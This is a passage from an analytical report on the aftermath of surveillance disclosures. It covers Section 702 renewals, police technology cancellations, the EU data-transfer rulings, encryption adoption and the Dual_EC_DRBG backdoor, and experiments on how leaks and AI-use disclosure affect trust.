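The 2008 act mainly legalized the exposed program, but it also required a court order to target an American abroad, which FISA had not done. This requirement was a small gain for civil-liberties groups, who had lost on the main issue.

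### One leak, two outcomes

Congress treated the two main programs in the first Snowden stories differently. The bulk collection of phone records affected nearly everyone in the United States, while PRISM, which operates under Section 702, targets foreigners.

In July 2013, the House rejected a proposal to defund the phone-records program by 217 votes to 205. In May 2015, a federal appeals court in New York ruled that the law the government relied on, Section 215 of the Patriot Act, had never authorized the program. The plaintiffs could bring this case because one of the leaked documents was an order to Verizon, and the American Civil Liberties Union was a Verizon customer. The people who sued over the earlier wiretapping had lacked that kind of proof, which a leaked document can provide and an insider's account, even a true one, may not.

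Section 215 was also due to expire on June 1, 2015, so the program's supporters could no longer save it by blocking a bill. Without a new law, the government would lose other powers as well. The Senate missed the deadline, and a day later President Obama signed the USA FREEDOM Act, which had passed the House by 338 to 88 and the Senate by 67 to 32. The act banned bulk collection and left the records with the phone companies. With a court's approval, the NSA could request records linked to a specific target.

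This smaller program also ended. In 2018 the NSA deleted hundreds of millions of records after finding that companies had sent it some records it had no right to receive. It then stopped using the system, and the legal authority for it expired in 2020.

PRISM continued after it was exposed. Congress, which had renewed Section 702 for five years in 2012, renewed it for six more in 2018 and another two in 2024. The dispute was mainly over officials' ability to search the collected messages for information on Americans. The 2024 law made 56 changes after officials had conducted hundreds of thousands of improper searches, according to CyberScoop, though critics feared that other parts of it expanded the government's powers. An amendment to require a warrant for most searches about Americans failed in the House in a 212-212 tie.

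The program's supporters struggled with its next renewal. Section 702 was due to expire in April 2026, and Congress first extended it for ten days. The House then voted 235 to 191 to renew it for three years, with tougher criminal penalties for abuse, according to ABC News' *House passes 3-year FISA reauthorization that will face challenges in the Senate* (2026). Fox News reported that the Senate rejected the bill and that the two chambers agreed on another short extension.

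On June 11 the House rejected another extension of Section 702, this one for three weeks. The extension needed a two-thirds majority and got 198 votes to 218. The Washington Examiner's *Congress misses deadline to pass extension of key spy program* reports that nineteen Republicans joined nearly every Democrat in opposing it. Section 702 lapsed the next night, which the Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) said was likely to be the first meaningful lapse in its history.

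The surveillance continued anyway because the secret court had approved another year of it in March, and that approval outlasts the statute, according to EPIC's *FISA Section 702 Almost Certain to Expire After House Votes Against Extension* (2026). EPIC is a privacy group that wanted reform, so it had an interest in playing down the danger of a lapse, but reports in the general press agree. The remaining legal risk, which Newsday raised, is that communications companies stop cooperating. Intelligence agencies could then lose a major source of information. The government says that more than 60 percent of the president's daily intelligence briefing relies on Section 702, according to Michigan Public (2026).

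Sledge (2026), in *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump's Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress*, reports that the court's approval runs until March 17, 2027. Democratic support collapsed in June without a new leak. Sledge attributes the collapse largely to President Trump's choice of Bill Pulte, a loyalist from the mortgage business, to run the office that oversees the intelligence agencies.

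*Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying* (Baratta, 2026) reports that Senator Mike Rounds described a plan in November to renew Section 702 by attaching it to the annual defense bill before the new Congress begins. Jim Himes, who is in line to chair the House Intelligence Committee, also wants to finish before January because he expects "a very different 702" if the next Congress writes it. Only 12 percent of voters wanted a renewal without reforms in a March poll reported in *Voters Strongly Oppose Trump Admin's Plans to Use AI for Spying, War* (2026) by Demand Progress, a group that campaigns for those reforms.

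The history allows a rough estimate. A common rule of thumb for rare events puts the chance of success on the next attempt at

$$\frac{s+1}{n+2},$$

where $s$ is the number of successes in $n$ earlier attempts. Reformers failed to win a general warrant requirement in all three renewals, which gives $1/5$, or 20 percent, for the fourth. The tie in 2024, the lapse and the incoming Democratic majorities all justify a higher figure, perhaps 40 percent, if the renewal slips into 2027. A renewal through the defense bill would make it much lower. Either way, the program that Snowden exposed is closer to serious restriction thirteen years later than it was in 2014, and distrust of the people now running the agencies has done more to bring this about than the memory of the leak.

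### Police programs

Local governments can act much faster. From 2012, the New Orleans police used Palantir's software to map people's connections and predict who might shoot someone or be shot. Palantir provided it for free, so the city council never had to approve spending on it. Council members learned of it from a news story in February 2018. About two weeks later, the mayor's office announced that the city would not renew the agreement.

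Baltimore's police also avoided a council vote by using private money. In 2016 wealthy donors paid for a small plane that photographed large parts of the city for hours at a time, so that analysts could follow people and cars backward or forward in time from a crime. A magazine revealed the flights that August, and they stopped within months. But the police brought the plane back in 2020, after public hearings and with the approval of the city's spending board. A new mayor ended the contract in February 2021. That June a federal appeals court ruled, by 8 votes to 7, that the city had violated the Constitution by tracking residents' movements without a warrant.

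New Orleans shows how a local ban can fail even after it becomes law. The council banned police use of facial recognition in December 2020, but in July 2022 it allowed the technology for investigating serious violent crimes, subject to certain checks. But from early 2023, officers received automatic phone alerts when cameras recognized a wanted person in the street. A private nonprofit, Project NOLA, ran the cameras, and again the city had no contract to vote on. The police superintendent paused the alerts in April 2025, shortly before a newspaper reported on them. Council members then considered an ordinance that would have legalized live facial recognition.

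The outcome for Clearview AI depended on where people lived. The company had collected billions of photographs from the internet so that police could identify people by their faces, and a newspaper investigation made this widely known in January 2020. Within a week, New Jersey's attorney general told prosecutors to stop using the service. In Illinois, an unusually strict state law on biometric data allowed civil-liberties groups to sue. In a 2022 settlement, Clearview agreed not to sell its database to most private companies nationwide, or to any Illinois police force for five years. Several European regulators fined the company, which has no offices in their countries and disputed their authority. Police in most American states could still use Clearview.

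Flock Safety's cameras openly record the license plates of passing cars, but many residents and some city officials didn't know who searched the data. In 2025 reporters found that local police had run searches for federal immigration agents. That August an Illinois audit found that Flock had given a federal border agency access to plate data from the state, and within days Evanston moved to end its contract. Austin had already let its contract lapse in June. Oak Park, Cambridge and Eugene also dropped Flock in 2025, and Santa Cruz did so in January 2026.

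These cancellations drew a lot of attention, but Flock claims more than 5,000 communities as customers, so even 50 departures would be less than 1 percent. The same exposure therefore suggests that cancellation was nearly certain in Evanston, where the audit showed that a state law had been broken, but very unlikely in a randomly chosen town with the cameras. Evanston drivers also still pass cameras in neighboring suburbs.

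Local governments reverse course faster than national ones. New Orleans took two weeks to drop Palantir and Evanston a few days to act on Flock, while Congress took almost two years to ban bulk phone-records collection. A city usually rents its surveillance tools, so it can end a program by not renewing the contract. Police can't classify a program as the NSA can. Council members also live among the people under surveillance, and they rarely have to worry about foreign spies or intelligence allies.

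Little evidence suggests that these city reversals last longer than federal ones. New Orleans's ban on facial recognition lasted 19 months, and Baltimore's plane was back in under four years, while the federal ban on bulk phone-records collection has lasted eleven years so far. The features that let a council act quickly also let the next council, or a police chief with a donor's money, undo its work. Baltimore's second reversal looks much more secure than its first because a constitutional ruling supports it.

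### Whether exposure works

FISA, the USA FREEDOM Act and the Baltimore ruling support the view that exposure works. In each case, a court or legislature forbade something an agency had been doing. Congress also acted against programs whose managers had powerful friends. Exposure can help reformers even after public anger has faded, because it gives them documents, plaintiffs and a list of demands to use when a law next comes up for renewal.

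The opposite view is that outrage changes little. Its most detailed defense, *Outrage without Consequences* (Steiger, Schünemann and Dimmroth, 2017), examines Germany, where the Snowden documents caused as much anger as anywhere. Chancellor Angela Merkel said spying among friends was unacceptable after learning that the NSA had targeted her phone. The paper compares such statements with what the government did.

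The German government sponsored a non-binding UN resolution on privacy. It tried and failed to negotiate a "no-spy agreement" with the United States. Parliament set up a commission of inquiry. In 2015 it emerged that the NSA had used its partnership with the BND to spy on European targets, and the Germans stopped sharing some information at one listening station until January 2016. In October 2016 parliament passed a law that, according to many experts, legalized what the BND had already been doing. In the clearest practical change, the government replaced Verizon with a German company as a telecommunications supplier.

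To explain this, Steiger and colleagues analyzed 287 official documents from the two years after the leaks, 131 from parliament and 156 from government bodies. Members of parliament mostly put freedom ahead of security, while officials tended to treat security as the condition for freedom. Both groups stressed the dangers of cyberspace and Germany's dependence on American intelligence. Parliament's demands for change were cautious, and they had almost disappeared by the time the discussion reached the ministries.

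The choice of documents weakens this explanation. They came from searches for "cyber security" and "cyber attack", terms that will naturally turn up texts about threats. A search for "NSA" or "privacy" might have turned up an angrier parliament and a more defensive government. It is also hard to tell whether the arguments caused the inaction, because a government that had already decided to keep its American partner would have made the same arguments to justify itself.

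Their account of what the government did is better supported, but it ends too early. In May 2020 Germany's Constitutional Court struck down key parts of the 2016 law after foreign journalists and press-freedom groups challenged it. The court held that the constitution protects the communications of foreigners abroad from German surveillance, and it gave parliament until the end of 2021 to write a new law. The replacement kept the surveillance and added independent supervision. Germany's response therefore looked like talk in 2014, legalization in 2016 and restriction in 2021.

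Those who think exposure works and those who think it doesn't disagree partly because the first group looks at whether the rules changed and the second looks at whether the capability survived. Exposure has a poor record of ending capabilities. The NSA still collects foreigners' messages from American companies, the BND still intercepts foreign traffic, Clearview still sells face searches, and the Pentagon's Maven continued after Google left. Of the large national programs in these cases that first became public through a leak, only bulk phone-records collection ended for good, and it had produced little intelligence the government couldn't get in other ways.

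Warrantless wiretapping, SWIFT tracking, phone-records collection and PRISM were all national programs exposed by leaks. None led to a policy reversal within a year, and only one did within two years. Since famous cases overstate the typical reaction, estimates of a 5 to 10 percent chance of reversal within one year and 15 to 20 percent within three seem reasonable for a leaked national program. For a city program that police hid from their own council, a one in three chance within a year is a fair guess.

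### What came before real reversals

Four conditions help in judging when to depart from those starting estimates. In the table, "expiring" means that a law, budget or contract would have run out without a new decision.

| Case | Domestic targets | Something expiring | Cross-party opposition | Court able to rule | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAMROCK and MINARET, 1978 | Yes | No | Yes | No | Restricted |
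| Total Information Awareness, 2003 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Moved, with limits |
| Warrantless wiretapping, 2008 | Partly | Yes | No | No | Mostly legalized |
| Phone records, 2015 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Restricted, later ended |
| Section 702, renewals of 2018 and 2024 | Mostly foreign | Yes | Partly | No | Renewed with changes |
| German foreign surveillance, 2016 | Mostly foreign | No | No | Not until 2020 | Legalized, later restricted |
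| Baltimore's plane, 2021 | Yes | Yes | Not relevant | Yes | Ended |

Reversal depends most on whether a program targets the government's own residents. Every clear reversal in the table protected those residents except the German one, which came from an unelected court. Congress has never ended an American program because of what it did to foreigners.

A program normally continues unless its critics pass a bill. When the law authorizing it is about to expire, its supporters need a majority in both chambers and the president's signature to renew it. This helped reformers in 2015 and in June 2026, but a deadline can also help the agency. In early 2008, supporters warned of a dangerous gap as the temporary surveillance law was running out. A forecaster also needs to check whether anything stops on the expiry date, since the court's yearly approval allowed surveillance under Section 702 to continue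 for nine months after the statute lapsed.

A reform is more likely to survive the next election if both parties opposed the program. The coalition against TIA included conservatives who feared federal power and liberals who feared Poindexter, and large majorities of both parties in the House voted for the USA FREEDOM Act. When only the party out of power objects, it may drop its objections once it takes office. Many Democrats who had attacked Bush's wiretapping in 2006 voted to legalize it in 2008.

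Courts have been powerful when someone could bring a case, but secrecy usually prevents that because people can sue only if they can prove the system affected them. The form of the exposure therefore matters. A customer list, a log of searches or a court order naming a company gives lawyers evidence they can use, while a general description of a capability may not.

These conditions overlap, because a program with domestic targets also tends to have willing plaintiffs and critics in both parties. Multiplying four separate adjustments would therefore double-count their effects, and seven cases are too few to show how much weight each condition should get.

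The benefits office meets most of the conditions. It reads the emails of the country's own residents, its contract with the American vendor will come up for renewal, and claimants can demand their files under European data-protection law and take them to a judge. In a close precedent, a court in The Hague stopped SyRI, a Dutch system that combined government records to flag possible benefit fraud, in February 2020 because the law behind it did not adequately protect private life. That lawsuit took about two years, however, and parliaments are rarely quicker. The chance that parliament will end or restrict the benefits office's system by law within twelve months seems to be about 10 to 15 percent. If the system ends in that time, it will most likely be because the office itself switches it off before a hearing or a contract renewal, which has a chance of perhaps one in three.

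## Lasting damage to trust among foreign governments, customers and engineers

By the end of 2015, Americans worried less about surveillance than they had before the Snowden leaks, and PRISM was still running. But outside Washington, some effects of the leaks were only beginning. That October, the European Union's highest court struck down an agreement that let companies send Europeans' data to the United States, and programmers were encrypting more and more of the web. The judges and programmers could act without a vote in Congress because they controlled the rules and software they were changing.

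Foreign customers could also act on their own, by leaving American technology companies. Most stayed, although analysts in 2013 expected large numbers to leave.

### Two data agreements struck down

Under a 1995 EU directive, companies could generally send personal data only to countries that protected it adequately. From 2000, American companies could meet this test by promising to follow the privacy principles of a scheme called Safe Harbor, which the European Commission accepted as adequate protection.

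Max Schrems, an Austrian Facebook user, complained to the Irish data regulator that Facebook's Irish subsidiary was sending data to American servers. He argued that the Snowden leaks showed US law did not protect this data from the NSA. The regulator rejected the complaint because the European Commission had approved Safe Harbor, the scheme covering such transfers. An Irish court then asked the EU's Court of Justice whether that approval prevented the regulator from investigating.

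In October 2015, the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that the Commission's approval of Safe Harbor, a framework for transferring personal data to the US, did not prevent national regulators from investigating complaints. It then struck down Safe Harbor itself. According to the court's *The Court of Justice declares that the Commission's US Safe Harbour Decision* (2015), Safe Harbor bound companies but not the US government, whose security demands overrode it, and Europeans had no legal remedy. The judges added that a law giving authorities general access to the content of communications violates the essence of the right to private life. In support, they cited two papers that the Commission had published five months after the first Snowden leaks.

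One user's complaint did more to produce this result than two years of official protest. *Institutionalizing personal data protection in times of global institutional distrust* (2016), a commentary on the case, notes that public outrage did not immediately lead to legal action from the EU.

The Commission approved a replacement, Privacy Shield, in 2016. The Court of Justice of the European Union struck it down in July 2020 after another case involving Schrems. According to the court's *The Court of Justice invalidates Decision 2016/1250* (2020), American surveillance programs still went beyond what was strictly necessary. The court also found that the new US ombudsperson for complaints was not independent enough and could not bind the intelligence agencies.

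Companies could still use standard contract clauses to send data abroad, but they now had to check whether the receiving country's law let them honor those clauses, and stop the transfers if it didn't. In 2023 the Irish regulator fined Facebook's owner, Meta, €1.2 billion for transfers that relied on such clauses. Data kept flowing to the United States throughout, and the NSA kept collecting it, so the rulings mainly imposed recurring legal costs and uncertainty on companies.

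A third agreement, the Data Privacy Framework, took effect in 2023 and is still in force. *EU, US officials unmoved by litigation potentially impacting Data Privacy Framework* (Duball, 2026) reports that more than 3,700 organizations participate. The EU's General Court upheld the framework in September 2025, and the French politician Philippe Latombe has appealed to the Court of Justice. *The European Commission's Rejection of Latombe* (Nash, 2025) describes the framework as politically fragile and vulnerable to shifts in Washington.

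One such shift came in June 2026, when the US Supreme Court ruled that the president could remove members of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) without cause. The European Commission's decision approving the framework relies on the "independent" FTC 259 times, according to *US Supreme Court just blew up EU-US Data Transfers* by noyb, Schrems's campaign group. Noyb wants the European Commission to withdraw its approval, and Schrems was drafting a new challenge in August. A European Commission official told Duball's conference audience that the ruling mainly concerns the commercial side of the framework rather than government access to data. That distinction is fair, but the body that reviews surveillance complaints rests on an executive order, which a president can change.

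The Court of Justice has struck down both of the agreements it has judged, so the rule of thumb used earlier for Section 702 gives a 3 in 4 chance that it strikes down the third. This is probably too high for Latombe's appeal, because a lower court has upheld the framework and judged it as it stood in 2023, before the changes in Washington. A 1 in 3 chance seems reasonable for the appeal, and a slightly better than even chance that at least one challenge will succeed by 2030.

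### The missing $35 billion

Castro (2013), in *How Much Will PRISM Cost the U.S. Cloud Computing Industry?*, forecast that American cloud companies would lose between $21.5 billion and $35 billion over three years. Castro worked at the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank. The loss in year $t$ was

$$L_t = M_t\,(s_t - s'_t),$$

where $M_t$ is foreign spending on cloud services, $s_t$ the American share expected without the leaks, and $s'_t$ the share expected after them. In the high estimate for 2016, this was $113.9 billion × (0.75 − 0.55), or $22.8 billion. Nearly two-thirds of the $35 billion therefore came from the most distant year.

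Castro estimated the lost market share from a survey that an industry group ran in the weeks after the first leaks. Ten percent of respondents outside the United States had cancelled a project with an American cloud provider, and 56 percent said they were less likely to use one. Castro concluded that American firms could lose 10 to 20 percent of the foreign market. But a customer who cancels one project may keep others, and people who were angry just after the leaks may still renew their contracts months later.

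The research firm Forrester's *The Cost of PRISM Will Be Larger Than ITIF Projects* put the possible loss even higher, at $180 billion. More than half of this would have fallen on providers outside the United States, as customers came to fear other governments' spying too. The analyst who calculated the figure called it "probably unrealistic" in the same article, so it's a mistake to cite it as a forecast of American losses.

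Two assessments in June 2015 pointed in opposite directions. ITIF said that losses would "likely far exceed" $35 billion but gave no new total (Fortune, 2015). *Government Spying Will Cost US Vendors Fewer Billions Than Initial Estimates* (Ferrara, 2015) used a Forrester survey of customers to estimate a three-year loss of $47 billion, mostly for traditional outsourcing firms, which run other companies' computer systems. Cloud services accounted for just over $500 million of that loss, and Castro had forecast about 40 to 70 times as much. The cloud loss was about 0.2 percent of the foreign revenue that Castro had expected without the leaks, though the two analysts may have defined the market differently.

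Revenue figures also show no mass departure of customers. According to Amazon, sales at its cloud business, AWS, grew by 49 percent in 2014, 70 percent in 2015 and 55 percent in 2016, nearly quadrupling overall. These figures are worldwide, and sales might have grown even faster without the leaks. But European customers didn't turn to local providers in the long run either. Those providers' share of their home market fell from 29 percent in 2017 to 15 percent in 2022, according to Synergy Research Group's *European Cloud Providers' Local Market Share Now Holds Steady at 15%* (2025).

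Customers found it easier to encrypt their files than to leave American cloud companies. If they kept the keys, the NSA could not read the files by going to the cloud company. More than 90 percent of those surveyed for Forrester's *PRISM's Business Impact* said the leak had increased the use of encryption, while fewer than a third of non-American companies had moved data away from American partners. Moving was also hard to justify because the alternatives were smaller and European governments had their own surveillance powers.

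Microsoft tested how much customers would pay for protection from American law with a German cloud service, announced in 2015, in which a Deutsche Telekom subsidiary controlled access to the data. Microsoft stopped taking new customers for the service in 2018 and later moved the existing ones to ordinary data centers in Germany.

The German government dropped an American supplier, Verizon, which had run a network linking ministries in Berlin and Bonn since 2010. DW's *Germany dumps Verizon* (2014) reports that the government announced in June 2014 that it would not renew the contract when it expired in 2015. A ministry spokesman said that Verizon's apparent legal duties to the NSA were one of the reasons. Deutsche Telekom, which was to take over, already handled the most sensitive communications, according to Fox Business' *German Gov't Cancels Verizon Contract in Wake of U.S. Spying Row*.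 Few commercial customers had the government's combination of sensitive data, a trusted replacement and a contract that was about to end.

### Encryption by default

Software companies could protect their users without asking them to do anything. In October 2013, newspapers reported that the NSA was tapping the links between Google's and Yahoo's data centers. Google was already encrypting its links and sped up the work. Yahoo turned on encryption for all webmail users in January 2014. In May 2014, the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes many of the internet's technical standards, declared that mass monitoring was an attack that designers of those standards should work to prevent. In 2016, WhatsApp finished giving its billion users end-to-end encryption, which keeps even the company from reading their messages.

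The network company Sandvine found that between early 2013, before the leaks, and early 2014, after them, the encrypted share of peak-hour traffic rose from 2.3 to 3.8 percent in North America and from 1.5 to 6.1 percent in Europe. These shares are low because video, then mostly unencrypted, made up so much of the traffic. The share of web pages that the Firefox browser loaded over an encrypted connection rose from under 30 percent at the start of 2014 to about 40 percent at the end of 2015, two-thirds at the end of 2017 and about 80 percent by 2020.

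Much of this growth had other causes. Gmail had used encryption by default since 2010, and Facebook began switching its users over in 2012. The nonprofit behind Let's Encrypt, which gives websites free encryption certificates, was founded in May 2013, a month before the first Snowden story. Google began favoring encrypted sites in its search rankings in 2014, and its Chrome browser later labeled unencrypted sites "not secure".

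James Clapper, the US director of national intelligence, said in 2016 that Edward Snowden's leaks had sped up the spread of commercial encryption by seven years. He attributed the estimate to the NSA, which had an interest in stressing the damage, and outsiders can't check it. Seven years seems high for the web, since free certificates were coming anyway. The leaks probably mattered more for the links between data centers, where companies had not expected an intruder.

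### A standard with a possible back door

Encryption depends on random numbers that an attacker can't guess. In 2006 the US standards agency, NIST, approved a generator called Dual_EC_DRBG, which the NSA had promoted. It uses two fixed points, $P$ and $Q$, on an elliptic curve, a mathematical structure in which multiplying a point by a secret number is easy but recovering that number is practically impossible. At each step, the generator uses its secret state $s_i$ to produce a new state and an output:

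$$s_{i+1} = x(s_iP), \qquad r_i = x(s_iQ),$$

where $x$ means the point's horizontal coordinate. Suppose that whoever chose the points knows a number $d$ for which $P = dQ$. They can reconstruct the point $s_iQ$ from the output and multiply it by $d$:

$$d(s_iQ) = s_i(dQ) = s_iP.$$

This reveals the generator's next state, and therefore every later "random" number. The generator hides 16 bits of each output, but a computer can quickly try all 65,536 possibilities.

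Two Microsoft researchers, Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson, pointed out this weakness in 2007. They did not accuse anyone of exploiting it, and the standard stayed in place. In September 2013 the *New York Times* reported that leaked NSA memos appeared to confirm that the agency had planted a weakness. Within days NIST advised people to stop using the generator, and later removed it from the standard. Nobody has publicly proved that the NSA knows $d$. In 2015 the network company Juniper discovered unauthorized code in its firewalls, and researchers found that someone had replaced the value of $Q$, which could give the intruder their own back door.

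The affair did more lasting damage to confidence in the NSA than in NIST. Outside experts who reviewed NIST in 2014 urged it to hire more cryptographers and depend less on the NSA. In 2018 delegates to the International Organization for Standardization rejected two NSA encryption designs, Simon and Speck, after experts from several allied countries objected. Companies around the world, however, have adopted NIST's new quantum-resistant cryptography standards, which it chose through an open international competition. NIST had used such competitions before the leaks, so it could return to a process that engineers already trusted.

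### Why some damage lasts

In Germany, the anger faded sooner than its effects. Jobs wrote in *Rethinking Trust*, around the end of 2014, that things had "cooled down a little" but could boil over again after the next incident. Other European countries seemed to have moved on, and Germans hardly debated Britain's similar surveillance. Jobs also suspected that the government's indignation had distracted people from its own role. But once Germany had decided to end its Verizon contract, it could do so even if people were no longer angry.

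Damage to trust lasts longest when people build it into laws, contracts or software, because someone then has to act to remove it, while an attitude can fade without anyone doing anything. A customer who joined the ChatGPT boycott of 2026, for instance, could resubscribe in a minute. An attitude with a half-life of six months falls to about a thousandth of its initial strength in five years. A law or technical default that has, say, a 5 percent chance of repeal each year has a $0.95^5$, or 77 percent, chance of surviving that long.

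Even formal changes can be reversed, though. Google deleted its pledge on weapons, and Microsoft's German cloud closed because too few customers wanted it. Encryption has lasted because a website gains almost nothing by turning it off, and doing so would trigger a browser warning that scares visitors. The European rulings are hard to undo because they rest on fundamental rights in the EU's treaties, which member states can change only unanimously. A forecaster should therefore ask who could undo a change and what they would gain.

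### Foreign AI and the fear of hidden access

Governments that avoid foreign AI and cloud services may fear that a supplier will secretly pass on their data, that a foreign government will cut off the service, or that their own technology industry will fall behind. Politicians often call all of these concerns "sovereignty", but only the first is a reaction to hidden access.

| Decision | Stated concern | Domestic supplier that benefits | Likely main motive |
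|---|---|---|---|
| Australia bans the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek from government devices, 2025 | Data access under Chinese law | None of importance | Hidden access |
| China questions Nvidia about possible back doors in its H20 chips, 2025 | Tracking and remote shutdown | Huawei | Mixed, with a strong industrial motive |
| The International Criminal Court decides to replace Microsoft's office software, 2025 | Dependence on an American supplier after US sanctions | None | Fear of a cutoff |
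| France tells officials to replace Zoom and Teams with a state-built tool, 2026 | Confidentiality and dependence | The state's own software and French cloud firms | Mixed |

Australia's decision is the clearest sign of distrust because its officials could still use American AI and it had no major chatbot of its own to protect. China kept customers from buying Nvidia's chips while promoting Huawei's, so its claim that Nvidia's chips had back doors would have been convenient even if it were false. Nvidia denied the claim. If neither an independent audit nor a locally run version would persuade a buyer to accept a product, the main motive is probably industrial policy or fear of being cut off.

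Some of the fear has a legal basis. In June 2025 a Microsoft executive told a French Senate inquiry under oath that the company could not guarantee it would never give French data to American authorities without French approval. But European purchasing has changed much less than the political rhetoric. The sovereignty debate had not visibly shifted European market shares by mid-2025, according to heise online's *European cloud market grows* (2025), and Poland bought Maven from Palantir, an American company, in November 2026.

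AI companies may still have more to lose than cloud companies did in 2013. A customer can encrypt stored files and keep the key, but a language model normally has to read a document to summarize it. The closest equivalent is for the customer to run an open model on its own computers. This keeps the data away from the model's developer, though it doesn't rule out hidden behavior in the model. As open models improve, customers can more easily leave a supplier they distrust.

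The benefits office could do this when its contract with the American vendor expires. If it keeps scanning emails, there is perhaps a one in three chance that the next contract will require a locally run model or a European supplier. The vendor's total European revenue would probably fall by less than 1 percent, unless the exposed manual showed that the vendor had also been secretly reading the claimants' emails.

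## Whether being found out costs more than disclosing

Real scandals rarely show how much of the anger is about the program itself and how much is about its concealment, because organizations choose what to hide. When listed companies announced a cyberattack themselves, their shares fell by an average of 0.7 percent over the next month. When outsiders discovered an attack that the company had kept quiet, the fall was 3.6 percent. The hidden attacks would probably have cost more even if the companies had disclosed them. Amir, Levi and Livne (2018), in *Do Firms Under-Report Information on Cyber-Attacks?*, concluded that managers disclose the less severe attacks and withhold the worse ones. Experiments avoid this problem by giving everyone the same facts and varying only how they came out.

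### The same facts, revealed in three ways

*The Damaging Effect of Leaks*, a 2026 Swiss preprint, describes an experiment in which 2,208 people read an invented news article about a bill to change the limits on air pollutants. In every version, the Federal Office for the Environment had drafted the bill with one outside group, either university scientists, environmental associations or industry associations. In some versions, the minister explained this at a press conference. In others, a newspaper found it in internal documents obtained through a freedom-of-information request or a leak. Readers then rated how trustworthy the minister and the drafting process seemed, from 0 to 10.

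The *Online Appendix for The Damaging Effect of Leaks* reports that the leak lowered trust in the minister by 0.69 points and trust in the process by 0.76, compared with the press conference. The records request made no detectable difference to either. Judging by the reported margins of error, the leak's effect was about 0.3 standard deviations (a measure of how much people's answers vary). An average minister would drop to about the 38th percentile.

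How people found out mattered at least as much as what they found out. At a press conference, admitting to help from industry associations rather than scientists lowered trust in the process by 0.47 points. When scientists had helped, a leak rather than a press conference lowered it by 0.66. But none of these facts was shocking, since governments often consult outside groups when they write laws. The preprint reports that leaks did more damage when the information was controversial, although for trust in the process, the increase from 0.66 to 1.00 when industry had helped was within sampling error.

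The result for records requests is evidence against the idea that people simply punish concealment, because the minister hadn't volunteered the information in that version either. Perhaps readers saw a transparency law working as it should. The wording may also have mattered. The German article used the word "Datenleck" (data leak) in the federal administration, which suggests poor computer security as much as a whistleblower, so readers may have been punishing carelessness. Inattention could also have hidden a small effect of the records request. Only 66 percent of respondents remembered how the information had come out, and those who read about the records request remembered it least well. Supporters of the minister's party did react to the request, trusting the minister about 0.6 points less than after a press conference.

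Other experiments found less of an effect. Mackeviciute ran two for a thesis, with 151 and 240 people, and found that city councils gained no extra approval by releasing information voluntarily. Experiments that small would often fail to detect an effect of 0.3 standard deviations. *Leaking Trust*, by Sparks and Hutchens, found that readers' reactions to a leak from the US Supreme Court depended mainly on their ideology. That subject was far more partisan than air-pollution limits, so how a program comes to light probably matters less when the program is partisan.

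### Admitting to AI use and getting caught

People who disclose that they used AI are trusted less, even when the disclosure is voluntary. *The transparency dilemma* (Schilke and Reimann, 2025) reports 13 experiments in which people judged professors, job applicants, designers, investment funds and others. The experiments had more than 5,000 participants in total (Ober, 2025, *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows*). Students trusted a professor 16 percent less after learning that the professor used AI for grading. Investors trusted firms 18 percent less when the firms' advertisements disclosed AI use, and clients trusted graphic designers who disclosed it 20 percent less. Gentler wording, such as saying that a human had checked the output, didn't prevent the loss of trust.

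The University of Arizona's *Being honest about using AI at work makes people trust you less* concludes that "the cover-up may be worse than the crime". In its experiments, trust fell least when AI use went undetected, further when people admitted it, and furthest when a third party exposed it.

In *How Does AI Disclosure Shape Trust?* (2026), Schilke and Reimann examined why disclosing AI use reduces trust. Participants thought that people who disclosed AI use worked in an unusual way and were less committed to the job and less authentic. If that explanation is right, disclosure should reduce trust less as AI use becomes normal, and only slightly for tasks that nobody expects a human to do.

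Disclosing AI use already does the discloser almost no harm in some settings. *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?*, a study of news readers, found that not every disclosure of AI use creates this dilemma. Hedrih (2026), in *Marking an informational text as AI-generated does not influence its ratings*, describes a German experiment in which an AI label on a nutrition text hardly changed how people rated it. But only about 42 percent of those who read the labeled text reported seeing any mention of a source. A notice that is easy to overlook does the discloser little harm, but it may also give little protection if a newspaper later presents the system as a secret.

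*The Disclosure Dilemma* came closest to testing the choice an agency faces. In December 2024, Long, Oyewole and colleagues showed 1,500 American adults four health messages from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the main US public health agency. Some people saw a label saying that AI had generated or edited the messages. Others saw no label, or one denying any use of AI. A final group saw no label but then read that, according to news reports, the CDC had been using AI for such messages and had decided not to disclose it. Humans had actually made all the messages, so differences in quality can't explain the results.

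People who learned of the AI use afterward rated the CDC's trustworthiness 0.50 points lower, on a 7-point scale, than people who had seen a label from the start. This difference is about a third of a standard deviation, close to the effect of the Swiss leak, though the country, the subject and the organization were all different.

The harm from the early label is less clear. Long and colleagues report that disclosure lowered the CDC's trustworthiness by 0.18 points, but also that early disclosure had no effect on the agency's credibility. These statements can both be true if the 0.18 is an average over all three groups that heard about AI, because a drop of 0.50 in one of three equal groups and no drop in the other two would average 0.17. The early label did lower the credibility of the messages by 0.18 points.

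Early disclosure also reduced learning, by 17 percent according to the paper. This figure seems to describe the odds of answering a question correctly. Since participants got about 79 percent of the questions right, a 17 percent drop in the odds would mean only about 3 percentage points fewer correct answers.

### Companies and regulators that confess

The advantage of confessing may depend on an organization's reputation. *Softening the Blow* (Fennis and Stroebe, 2013) reports three small experiments with Dutch students. In one, 65 students read that a company's cholesterol drug could cause headaches, and could then order a free health check on CD-ROM from the company. Fifty-nine percent ordered the disc when the company had announced the problem itself, compared with 13 percent when an outside agency had discovered it. With so few students, the true gap could be anywhere from about 25 to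 65 percentage points.

The other two experiments, with 71 and 74 students, also varied the company's record. In one, about a chemical spill in the Rhine, a company with a poor record scored 2.83 out of 5 for trustworthiness if it reported the spill itself and 2.31 if an environmental group exposed it. A company with a good record scored about 2.8 either way. Fennis and Stroebe suggest that people don't expect candor from a disreputable company, so a confession impresses them more. Most Americans already think businesses are too secretive about AI, so many companies that use it may be more like the company with a poor record.

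An organization that confesses can't control how journalists report the confession. In June 2016 the AFM, the Dutch financial regulator, announced that it had made an error in supervising the financial markets. Grimmelikhuijsen, De Vries and Zijlstra (2018) knew of the announcement in advance and surveyed the same 564 people before and after it for *Breaking bad news without breaking trust*. At the start of the second survey, some people read the regulator's apologetic press release, some read one of three real news articles, and a control group read nothing.

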